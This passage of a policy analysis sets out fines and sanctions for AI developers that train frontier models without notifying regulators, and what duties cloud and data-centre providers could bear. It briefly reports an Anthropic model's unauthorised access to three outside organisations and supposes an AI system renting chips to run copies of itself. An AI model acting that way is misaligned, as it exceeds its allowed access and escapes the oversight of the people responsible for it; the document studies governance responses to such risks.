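Economists usually start with Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people weigh up an offence as they would a risky investment, so the deterrent is the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a fine deters if

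fine > gain ÷ chance of being caught.

Suppose that hiding a run is worth $500 million more to a developer than declaring it, and that the regulator finds half of all hidden runs. The fine has to exceed $1 billion for hiding to be the worse choice on average. If the regulator found 90 per cent of hidden runs, $556 million would be enough, but if it found only 10 per cent, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion.

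The gain in this formula is how much more the developer makes by hiding the run than by declaring it, which is usually much less than the value of the model. If declaring the run would have meant a two-week review while the chips did other work, hiding it saved about $25 million, based on the earlier estimate of $1.8 million a day, and a fine of a little over $50 million would deter the developer. A gain of $500 million is plausible if the developer expected the regulator to forbid the run, or if a few weeks' lead would decide who won a market.

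*The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) bases the fine on the harm done instead of the offender's gain. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it does will go ahead only if it gains more than everyone else loses. This makes sense for pollution, because some factories do more good than harm. It doesn't suit a notice requirement well, because filing takes an afternoon and the public gains nothing when a developer fails to file. The law should aim to prevent every deliberate breach, so the developer's gain is a better basis for the fine.

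Here is how three possible penalties would work for a breach that lasts 60 days:

| Penalty | Total after 60 days | Largest gain it outweighs if half of breaches are caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter a $500 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | $60 million | $30 million | Too small even at 100 per cent |
| $10 million a day | $600 million | $300 million | 83 per cent |
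| 3 per cent of a $60 billion turnover | $1.8 billion | $900 million | 28 per cent |

A fine of $1 million a day is enough to stop a developer from skipping a two-week review, but it would do little to deter one from hiding a run worth $500 million.

These totals assume that the developer pays the maximum, which is far from certain, as Illumina's withdrawn fine shows. If a regulator collected fines from only half of the developers it caught, the chance in the formula would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, and the necessary fine would rise to $2 billion. That is more than the EU could impose on a company with a turnover of $60 billion.

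Stopping the run helps, because a developer that loses its head start loses the gain as well as paying the fine. If every run that the regulator found was stopped before it paid off, the condition would become

fine > gain × (1 − chance of being caught) ÷ chance of being caught,

which in the example gives $500 million instead of $1 billion. Better detection helps in a similar way and is fairer to honest companies. Becker's formula seems to recommend hiring few inspectors and setting enormous fines, but a developer that miscounts its compute in good faith would then face an enormous fine too.

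### The penalties in force and in the bills

The last column of this table applies each scale to a developer with a turnover of $60 billion and a single violation lasting 60 days.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What it punishes | Maximum | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | In force | Breaches by model providers, including a missing notice of a run | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.8 billion |
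| California SB 53 | In force | Missing documents and incident reports, false statements, breaking one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Breaches of its safety and reporting duties | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | House bill | Developing a frontier model while unregistered | $10,000 a day | $600,000 |
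| FRONTIER Act, other duties | House bill | Missing frameworks, audits and reports | $1 million a day | $60 million |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | House bill | Defying an order | $10 million a day | $600 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Senate bill | Breaches of the bill | $250,000 a day | $15 million |
| California SB 27 | Introduced 7 December 2026 | Breaches of limits on AI research | $1 million or an unspecified share of global revenue a day, whichever is higher | At least $60 million |

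Of the laws already in force, only the EU's can punish a developer for not announcing a training run. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to base the fine on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to take account of any commitments the provider has made. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The article also mentions periodic penalty payments, usually daily fines, but sets no rate for them.

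The alternative maximum of €15 million applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. This is a weakness because a frontier developer may have investors but almost no sales. Such a start-up could spend $174 million on chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP and risk a fine of about a tenth of that. For a run ten times larger, the maximum would still be €15 million. An early version of California's SB 1047 would have avoided this problem by tying the fine to the cost of developing the model. According to the law firm Benesch, the fine could reach 10 per cent of that cost, excluding labour, and 30 per cent for later violations. For the larger run, that would have meant up to $174 million for a first violation.

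#### State laws

The clause of California's SB 53 that Kodama and Chen quote scales the fine to the severity of the violation. It covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has duties under the act but can't be fined under this clause for ignoring them. Under the act, the state's attorney general enforces the penalties.

In November, New York opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state can take action against companies that don't register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. Fines in New York rise for repeat violations, which roughly accounts for fault. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits to requirements like California's, so it is unlikely to punish a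 missing training notice either.

#### Federal bills

The registration penalty in the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a fine for a missing notice. The U.S. House bill requires a large developer to file a statement of its name, offices, main owners and contacts before developing a frontier model. The penalty for developing one without filing is a fixed $10,000 a day, whether the company forgot or refused. At $2.50 per chip-hour, running a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $10,000 about every two and a half minutes.

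A developer that fails to register also violates Section 4 of the bill, which carries a general penalty of up to $1 million a day. But courts usually let a specific provision override a general one, so the lower penalty of $10,000 a day would probably apply. That penalty may be meant for late paperwork, since it also covers unpaid fees. It covers false information in the statement too, though, and a company that lied about who owned it deserves a larger fine.

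The power to seek an injunction may matter more than the fines. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce any duty in Section 4, including the ban on developing a model while unregistered. A judge could therefore order an unregistered company to stop training until it filed, without any finding of danger. If Congress added notices of individual runs to the registration statement, the same clause would let a court stop an undeclared run.

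The higher federal penalty of $1 million a day predates the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the same maximum in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that came before the bill. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on mandatory testing also uses the figure, according to Legisletter.

Two bills sponsored by Senator Mark Warner set fines differently, one with a maximum and the other with a minimum. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports that Warner and Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* describes the other bill, which would fine a developer at least $100,000 a day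 for not registering a model and giving its weights to the National Security Agency 21 days before putting it on the market. A minimum stops a regulator from letting a favoured company off with a token sum, but it also rules out the leniency that an honest mistake deserves. The fine under this bill applies only while the model is available, so a developer that kept its model for internal use would owe nothing.

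American agencies may have trouble imposing large fines on their own authority. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, the defendant has a right to a jury trial. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by requiring the Attorney General to sue for the penalty. This makes the process slower than the EU's, where the European Commission sets the fine and the company has to go to court to challenge it.

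#### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would punish developers that exceed limits on the amount and speed of their AI research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. A very large developer could devote only a set share of its compute to frontier research and development, which includes training. It would also have to wait for a set period after changing a model's weights before using that model to speed up its own research. The bill defines a very large developer as one that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. It does not yet specify the share of compute or the length of the wait.

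The percentage of revenue is also blank, and because the fine is charged daily, even a tiny percentage would matter. For a company with $60 billion in revenue, 0.05 per cent would be $30 million a day, or $1.8 billion after 60 days, which equals the EU's maximum. At 0.001 per cent, the fine would be only $600,000 a day, so the alternative of $1 million a day would apply and the total after 60 days would be $60 million.

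An undeclared run would violate SB 27 if it took the developer over its research limit, but the state might not find out. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, yet they consider its verification too weak. Developers would publish reports on how they divide their compute, but independent checks of those reports would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the limit on research, and the regulator would have no power to audit them before then. Each developer could also choose how to count its operations. A low chance of being caught calls for a higher fine, so legislators have reason to set a high amount where the bill leaves the fine blank, or to start the audits earlier.

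Lifland and colleagues also worry that the bill's penalties are too weak because none are criminal. This matters most for executives who deliberately hide research, since only the company would pay the fine.

### Enforcement so far

Up to early December, the European Commission had used its new powers over model providers mainly to ask questions. It has not announced a fine under Article 101.

According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August and included additional questions about safety duties for providers of systemic-risk models. Mills says the requests went to more than 30 recipients on 1 September.

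Further requests followed the summer's two incidents with AI agents: the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

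None of this concerned a missing training notice, but requests for information could make a failure to notify easier to punish, because misleading answers carry their own fine. If the AI Office regularly asked every large provider about its current and planned training runs, a developer with a hidden run would have to reveal it or commit a second violation that is easier to prove. Regular requests would also make it harder for a company to claim that nobody there had thought about the threshold.

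### Sanctions other than fines

Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and the executives who hid the run may not be affected. Other sanctions limit the company's ability to train models or penalize the people responsible.

#### Loss of access to chips

For a frontier developer, losing access to chips could be worse than any fine in the table. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE admitted to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped.

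The ban lasted three months. President Trump intervened on ZTE's behalf, and the company paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American compliance monitors. Losing its supplies forced ZTE within weeks to make changes that an earlier penalty of more than $1 billion had not, but the ban was so severe that the US government soon wanted to end it.

An AI regulator could make the sanction milder by limiting how many chips a developer may use for training while letting it keep serving customers. The regulator would need usage records to check compliance, as it would when letting a paused cluster do other work.

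#### A ban on large training runs

A regulator could also ban a developer, for a fixed period, from starting another run above the threshold. Unlike a halt, this would be a punishment, so it should be imposed only after a finding of fault.

Such a ban has an advantage over a fine when the developer hid the run to save time, because the deterrence formula can be applied in weeks instead of dollars. If hiding a run saves three weeks and the regulator finds half of all hidden runs, a ban of more than six weeks outweighs the gain on average. The regulator doesn't have to estimate what three weeks are worth, and the ban affects a start-up with no revenue as much as a company with $60 billion. However, this calculation assumes that all weeks are equally valuable, and a developer might accept a six-week ban next year to be first on the market now.

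#### Forfeited profits

Making a developer forfeit its gains deters too little on its own, because a developer that only has to return its profit when caught loses nothing by training without notice. Forfeiture works if the regulator adds a fine, as in the formula for a run that is stopped in time.

The profit from a single run is also hard to measure. The model may have written code or training data for other models, and a developer spending heavily on growth may report no profit. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court limited what the American securities regulator can recover in this way to net profits. An AI statute could avoid the accounting by using the cost of the run as a minimum estimate of its value, since the developer presumably expected to earn at least that much.

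A developer with a high valuation but little cash could pay its fine in shares. The law professor John Coffee proposed such "equity fines" in 1981. A developer worth $60 billion could hand over shares worth $1.8 billion without cutting its spending on safety or security. The government should sell the shares quickly, because a regulator that owns part of a developer has a reason to want that developer's next model to succeed.

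#### Bans on individuals and prosecution

Unlike a fine, which a company can pay on a manager's behalf, a ban falls on the manager personally. British courts can disqualify an unfit company director for up to 15 years. An AI law could similarly bar someone who knowingly hid a training run from directing large runs anywhere in the industry. Few people have the experience to lead such runs, so the threat of a ban would matter to those who would have to approve or conceal an unreported one.

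The FRONTIER Act reserves prison for people who wilfully violate an emergency order, or who wilfully direct or induce someone else to. They could face up to ten years and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The bill has no criminal penalty for developing a model while unregistered. But lying to a federal agency about something material is already a federal crime, with up to five years in prison in most cases. If federal law required notice, an executive who signed a notice with an invented compute figure could therefore be prosecuted even if the AI statute had no criminal penalties.

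Criminal cases are slow and require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they suit deliberate concealment much better than carelessness. If every missed notice could lead to prison, engineers would hesitate to write down that a run might cross the threshold, and the regulator would lose the records it relies on.

#### Publicity

Publishing the name of a developer that broke the rules costs almost nothing. How much this deters developers probably depends on who the violation harms. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimates that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. But in a 2005 study of companies that broke environmental laws, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that share prices fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, which suggests little damage to reputation.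 Investors stop trusting a company that lies to them, whereas the people harmed by pollution are often not the polluter's customers.

A missed notice is more like pollution, because the people at risk are mostly those who don't do business with the developer. Customers may be pleased to get a better model sooner. Publicity would work better if the finding concerned something customers cared about, such as the developer giving the regulator false security records.

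### Choosing between them

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) arranged sanctions in a pyramid, an approach that regulators in many fields have adopted. At the wide base, the regulator persuades and advises. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warning letters, civil penalties, prosecution, suspending the company's licence and finally revoking it. Once the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that companies are more willing to settle matters at the base when they know the regulator can go to the top.

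In the original pyramid, the severity of sanctions depends on how a company responds, not on how much it was to blame. That works for a factory that an inspector visits several times a year. But a frontier developer attempts only one or two large runs a year, by Belfield's estimate, so a regulator that always began with persuasion would let a dishonest developer hide one run before facing a serious sanction. A better approach would use the developer's degree of fault to decide where it enters the pyramid, and its later conduct to decide whether it moves up or down.

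| Level, from the base | Sanction | Where developers with this fault start | What would move them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning and corrected notice | Blameless error, or a first honest mistake the developer reports itself | Missing another notice |
| 2 | Published finding and a modest fine | Negligence | Failing to repair its compute records |
| 3 | Fine larger than the expected gain | Recklessness | Ignoring further warnings from its own staff |
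| 4 | Forfeited gain, a further fine and a temporary ban on large runs | Knowing violation | Misleading the investigation |
| 5 | Prosecution and bans for the people responsible, with a longer ban on large runs for the company | Deliberate concealment | Hiding another run or defying a halting order |
| 6 | Loss of access to chips for training | None | |

No developer starts with the most severe sanction, because it might end the developer's business and the regulator should first have tried something less drastic. The regulator should also be able to lighten a sanction. For example, a company that knowingly failed to give notice but then handed over every log and removed the executives involved might pay the fine and avoid the ban.

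The pyramid governs only punishment, so the regulator can still halt a dangerous run by a developer at level 1.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a regulator with this much discretion might grow too friendly with the companies it oversees. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the same right to go to court. Training plans are too sensitive to share that widely. The FRONTIER Act applies the idea more practically by letting state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports sue for the penalties in Section 4, unless the federal Attorney General has already brought a case.

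### Where sanctions stop working

#### When the harm is larger than the company

A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little financial incentive to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this effect. Suppose an undeclared run has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average loss is $10 billion, so society would want the developer to spend up to that amount to prevent it. But if the developer's assets are worth $60 billion, its own average loss is only $600 million, and on purely financial grounds it would spend no more than that. Raising the maximum fine to $1 trillion wouldn't change this, because the developer could still lose only $60 billion.

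When a training run could cause more harm than its developer could pay for, the law has to rely on preventing the run from becoming dangerous. A fine for failing to give notice still helps, because it only has to exceed what the developer gains by not giving notice, and a large company can usually pay that much easily. A developer could try to limit its losses by training through a subsidiary with no assets, so the parent company should be liable as well.

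#### When the breacher has nothing left to lose

A penalty can also be too heavy. The economist George Stigler pointed out in 1970 that if minor and serious offences carry the same punishment, offenders have no reason to stop at the minor one. If a developer expected to pay the full 3 per cent of turnover as soon as it missed the deadline, finishing the run would not increase its fine. Article 101 refers to the duration of a breach, so the Commission can avoid this problem by reserving the maximum for long and deliberate breaches.

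Daily fines give a developer a reason to stop, but they also make it expensive to confess. At $10 million a day, a developer that came forward on day 30 would owe $300 million. If it stayed silent until day 60 with a 50 per cent chance of being caught, it would owe the same amount on average and have a finished model. A 90 per cent discount for coming forward would cut the fine for confessing on day 30 to $30 million. The developer would then do better to confess unless finishing in secret was worth more than $270 million to it. The discount should apply even to deliberate breaches, though a smaller one might be enough for a developer that was about to be found out.

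#### When a court finds the fine excessive

American courts might also reject a fine that deterrence theory recommends, because the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. The leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerned a failure to report. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without making the declaration that the law required for sums over $10,000. The government wanted to keep all of the money, but the Supreme Court held that this would be grossly disproportionate, because the money was lawful and the government had lost only the information that the cash was leaving the country.

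A developer that failed to announce a harmless run could argue that a $1 billion fine violates the Excessive Fines Clause, as a traveller successfully argued over unreported cash in United States v. Bajakajian. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the clause protects companies, and hiding a frontier run may well deprive the government of more important information than hiding cash. But Becker's formula increases the fine when breaches are hard to detect, whereas the Court compared the fine with the seriousness of the offence. Evidence of concealment or danger would make a large fine much easier to defend, which is another reason to investigate fault before setting it.

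#### When the government needs the company

Governments hesitate to use sanctions that could destroy an important company. A common cautionary example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which was one of the world's five largest when prosecutors charged it in 2002 with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients left, and the firm collapsed before the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

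The leading AI developers may be even harder to punish. Their governments depend on their models and see them as assets in competition with other countries. A developer that knows this will doubt that its government would impose the harshest sanctions. It may also value being first far more than it fears any fine. If executives believe that being first is worth $100 billion and that they have an even chance of being caught, only a fine of more than $200 billion would deter them, and a government is unlikely to impose one that large on a company it relies on.

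Smaller and more targeted sanctions are more credible. The government could ban a company from large training runs for six weeks without losing access to its existing models, which would stay available to everyone else too, and removing the executives who hid a run would leave the company intact. The state attorneys general in the FRONTIER Act could also make sanctions more credible, since they have less reason than the federal government to protect a national champion. But the bill lets only the federal Attorney General sue over a violation of an emergency order, so a developer that defied such an order would face the bill's largest fines only if the administration chose to pursue them.

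## Responsibility of data centres and cloud companies

Belfield would let a government penalise the data centre as well as the developer. A compute provider that rents chips to a developer doesn't design the training run, and may not know that the customer is training a model.

American courts have long had to decide when a supplier shares the blame for a customer's crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat sellers of sugar and yeast as conspirators merely because they knew that their customers made illegal spirits. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a drug company that kept selling one doctor far more morphine than a lawful practice could need after officials had warned it about such sales. Morphine was a restricted drug, and the size of the orders should have made the seller suspicious.

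A cloud company that rents 40,000 chips to one customer for three months should ask what they are for, much as a supplier should ask about a bulk order of morphine. Few customers need that many chips, and most who do are training large models or serving millions of users. A rental of a few dozen chips doesn't call for the same scrutiny. But the comparison with morphine works only if the law requires notice of large training runs. Without that duty, a customer who starts a run unannounced has done nothing wrong, and the provider has no notice to check for.

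### What a compute provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what providers know about their customers' work, partly by interviewing six of them.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Yes | Often, with false documents or shell companies |
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
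| Power use and traffic between machines | Usually, for maintenance | Yes, but the job becomes less efficient |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect it | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, training data and model design | No, by design | Not applicable |
| Purpose of the job | Only what the customer says | Easily |

A provider can estimate from the order alone how much computation a customer could perform. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, 40,000 chips could perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the customer would pass 10^26 FLOP if it achieved about a third of that speed. At the 40 per cent assumed in earlier examples, it would reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

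Working out what kind of job is running is harder. Heim and colleagues cite software that sorted AI jobs into ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. But most of the test data came from jobs that researchers ran themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre. An error rate of 5 per cent may also be too high if each error leads to a report to a regulator.

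Cloud providers can't normally inspect their customers' code or data, and customers would object strongly to giving them access. Some chips have a sealed area that could eventually let a customer prove a single fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. Nobody has yet fully tested this method in commercial use.

A provider can judge the size of a training run much better than its danger. Lawmakers can fairly expect it to notice that a customer is probably training a very large model, but not that the model could help someone make a weapon.

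### Four possible duties

#### Knowing the customer

Banks must check who their customers are, a practice called "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending this practice to compute providers. The scheme would apply to customers using about as much compute as the most capable models of the time, such as GPT-4, had needed. The provider would verify the customer's company registration, its directors, and the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would also ask what the computing was for and watch for use that didn't match the answer.

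Customers often buy more capacity as a project grows, so Egan and Heim want providers to monitor each customer's running total and complete the checks before the customer reaches the threshold. They say the checks would also help if an AI system tried to rent chips for itself, perhaps to run copies of itself, because it would have to pass as a legitimate company.

#### Reporting large jobs

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep most records to themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, although they accept that regulators may want automatic reports of large training runs. Automatic reports are better for detecting undeclared runs because the provider wouldn't have to accuse a valuable customer of anything. It would state the customer, the number of chips and the dates, and the regulator would compare these with the notices it had received.

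#### Checking for a notice

Heim and colleagues also propose that a provider could demand proof of notice before it supplies the chips. This is probably the most useful of the four duties, because it could prevent an undeclared run instead of detecting one. It would also catch most honest mistakes, since a developer that forgot to file would find out before training began.

The proof could be a receipt number from the regulator, with a compute limit attached. It should contain nothing about the model, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to developers and also build competing models. A customer without a receipt could sign a declaration that it was serving models to users or training several small ones. The provider would then check whether the power use and network traffic matched the declaration.

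#### Cutting off service

Providers can already suspend accounts, and routinely do when customers don't pay. They can also take milder steps, such as stopping one job or reducing the number of chips. But Heim and colleagues point out that the US government would need new legal authority to make providers halt training runs. In 2024 it could restrict foreign customers under emergency economic powers, mainly over malicious cyber activity, and demand information from domestic companies under the Defense Production Act. Neither power let it order a provider to stop a domestic run because the developer had broken a safety rule.

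That gap remains in December 2026. The FRONTIER Act would partly fill it, since a cloud company that knowingly helped a developer defy an emergency order would risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day. But a missing notice alone wouldn't justify such an order.

### What became of these proposals

The Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies on 29 January 2024. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, and the government would learn when foreigners used American services to train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* is still listed as a proposal.

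California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered domestic customers too. It would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model, assess whether they intended to do so, and be able to shut down those customers' computing promptly.

#### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* on 19 December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review powerful models before release, and it treated data centres and cloud companies separately.

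Anyone who owned a data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections for training, would have had to report their name and its location. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples. A site with half as many chips could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days without its owner having to report it. Because the duty fell on owners, it would have covered developers with their own data centres.

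The bill would have required cloud companies to check only their foreign customers. They would have had to collect each customer's name, internet address, ultimate owners and where it would use the service, and report customers who might endanger national security. An American developer could have rented 100,000 chips without any check. The bill didn't require data centres to report what their chips were doing, and it gave officials no express power to order a cut-off. However, the Attorney General could have asked a court for "appropriate relief" to enforce the bill's requirements.

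The penalties took little account of fault. Any breach, including a data centre's failure to report its address, carried a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the bill required the official in charge to impose one. Only people who knowingly deployed a model that the office had prohibited could be imprisoned. The bill defined deployment as something a developer does, so even a data centre that deliberately helped would probably have escaped that penalty. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, 15 days after its introduction.

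#### A turn towards export controls

Since then, the US government has been more concerned with Chinese companies renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concluded that, without the rule, no US export control would restrict renting cloud computing as such. The chips themselves were still subject to export controls.

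On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department didn't regard cloud services as exports, and the bill would let the department license remote access and penalise violations. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), two House members introduced a Cloud Security Act in June under which providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

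The Commerce Department issued a rule without waiting for Congress. Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit in the department's unit of chip performance. That limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, which would take more than a year to reach even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. The rule also adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between buildings.

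None of these measures covers an undeclared training run by an American developer in the United States, and the EU's duty to notify doesn't apply to data centres that only rent out chips.

### When a provider "knows"

The November rule applies only when a company has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Under American export law, this includes being aware that the use is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department published warning signs and recommended checks for companies dealing with new customers and cloud providers, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* warns that ignoring such a sign could be enough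 for the department to act.

This definition suits compute providers, who can rarely be certain about a job they can't inspect. Suppose the customer with 40,000 chips says it is serving users, but the traffic between machines looks like training and the customer won't produce a receipt. The provider doesn't have proof, but it is aware of a high probability that the customer is training without notice, which counts as knowledge under the export standard.

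The definition is less useful against a provider that collects no information and so never sees a warning sign, since wilful ignorance is hard to prove. Banking law handles this better because it requires banks to identify customers, assess risks, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. A bank that doesn't monitor accounts has broken the law even if no criminal used it.

A duty to look for unreported training runs still needs enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. The penalty also led customers to split large transactions into smaller ones, and customers of cloud companies might split training runs in the same way.

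American banking law also grades its penalties. Negligent violations bring small fines unless they form a pattern, while wilful ones bring larger fines and can also be crimes. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. A regulator also capped the assets of its American retail banks so that the company couldn't keep growing while it repaired its controls.

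### A scale of fault for providers

A fair scale for providers would combine the duty to check that applies to banks with the definition of knowledge that applies to exporters. It would resemble the scale for developers, but would be based on what the provider did about the information it had or should have collected.

| Provider | Example with the 40,000 chips | Suitable sanction |
|---|---|---|
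| Deceived | It checks a receipt and a declaration, and both are convincing forgeries | None, if it helps the investigation |
| Careless | It never asks for a receipt | A modest fine and an outside audit of its checks |
| Ignored warnings | Its engineers report that the job looks like training, and sales staff tell them to drop it | A fine of up to twice the rent, and a temporary limit on new large contracts |
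| Active accomplice | It splits the job among false accounts so that no report shows its full size | Prosecution of those involved, a larger fine, and a ban on hosting large training runs |

The careless provider saves only the trouble of a simple check, so a modest fine is enough to outweigh its gain. The provider that ignores warnings does it to keep the contract. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the contract is worth $216 million. If 30 per cent of that is profit, the provider gains $65 million. American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, which would be $432 million here. By Becker's formula, a fine of that size deters if the chance of being caught is above 15 per cent:

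65 ÷ 432 ≈ 0.15.

A provider that fails in its own duties should be liable even if the developer filed a notice, though the penalty should then be small. The provider can also be more at fault than the developer, for example if the developer honestly miscounted its compute but the provider's bills showed the correct figure and the provider didn't send the required report.

Cutting a complicit provider off from all new chips would be too harsh in most cases because its other customers would suffer. A ban on hosting large training runs is more precise. It resembles the cap on TD Bank, which limited the company's growth but let customers keep their accounts.

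### Hard cases

#### The developer owns the data centre

If the developer owns the chips, no independent company checks for a receipt or decides whether to report the job. Heim and colleagues warn that such developers, and those with close financial ties to their cloud companies, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and rules to keep the development and computing sides of such a business sufficiently independent.

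When a developer runs its own data centre, the provider's duties should still apply to the part of the company that operates it. Otherwise, a developer could escape those duties by building its own data centre. The data centre's manager could have a personal duty to check for a receipt for the required notice before starting a large job, and to send usage reports straight to the regulator. If the company breaks both the developer's and the provider's duties, the regulator should treat what the data-centre staff knew as the developer's knowledge and set one combined penalty. Fining the same people twice for one decision would add little, but disabling the internal check is a good reason for a higher fine.

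#### The run is spread over several providers

A developer could also split a run among providers so that none sees enough compute to trigger a check. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult if the threshold is just above the compute used to train the largest existing models. The next generation typically needs about ten times as much, so the developer would have to find and coordinate more than ten providers with large clusters.

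That argument works for a run of 10^27 FLOP under a threshold of 10^26, but a run of 1.5 × 10^26 would need only two providers. The developer could train at one for a month, then copy the checkpoint to the other and continue, without connecting the two.

If providers had to report every customer that used more than 10^25 FLOP, a lower threshold, the developer would need at least 15 providers to hide the smaller run. Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer computing at the rate of a frontier run deserves attention before its total is large. The regulator, rather than the providers, should add up the reports. Egan and Heim note that American antitrust law may restrict competing providers from sharing customer information, and a cloud company shouldn't learn what its rivals are selling anyway.

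When a customer splits an undeclared training run across several providers, each provider's fault would depend on what it could see. A provider that accurately reported its share of the computing is not at fault, but it is an accomplice if it advised the customer to stay just below the reporting limit.

#### The cut-off harms other customers

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, trains on 70,000 of them and uses the other 30,000 to run a model that hospitals depend on. Closing the account would stop both, and shutting down the building could also affect unrelated companies. An order to halt the run should therefore name the training cluster. The provider can take back those machines or cut the connections between them and leave the rest running.

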